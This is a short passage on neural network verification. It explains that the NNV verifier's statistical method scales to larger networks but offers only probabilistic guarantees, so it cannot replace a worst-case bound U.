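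For some networks, even a rough U may take too much computation or be too large to help. The verifier NNV offers a statistical method for these cases. Ladner and colleagues say it scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee can hold for most inputs drawn from a chosen distribution even if a rare input produces a much larger difference, so it cannot replace U in the interval.
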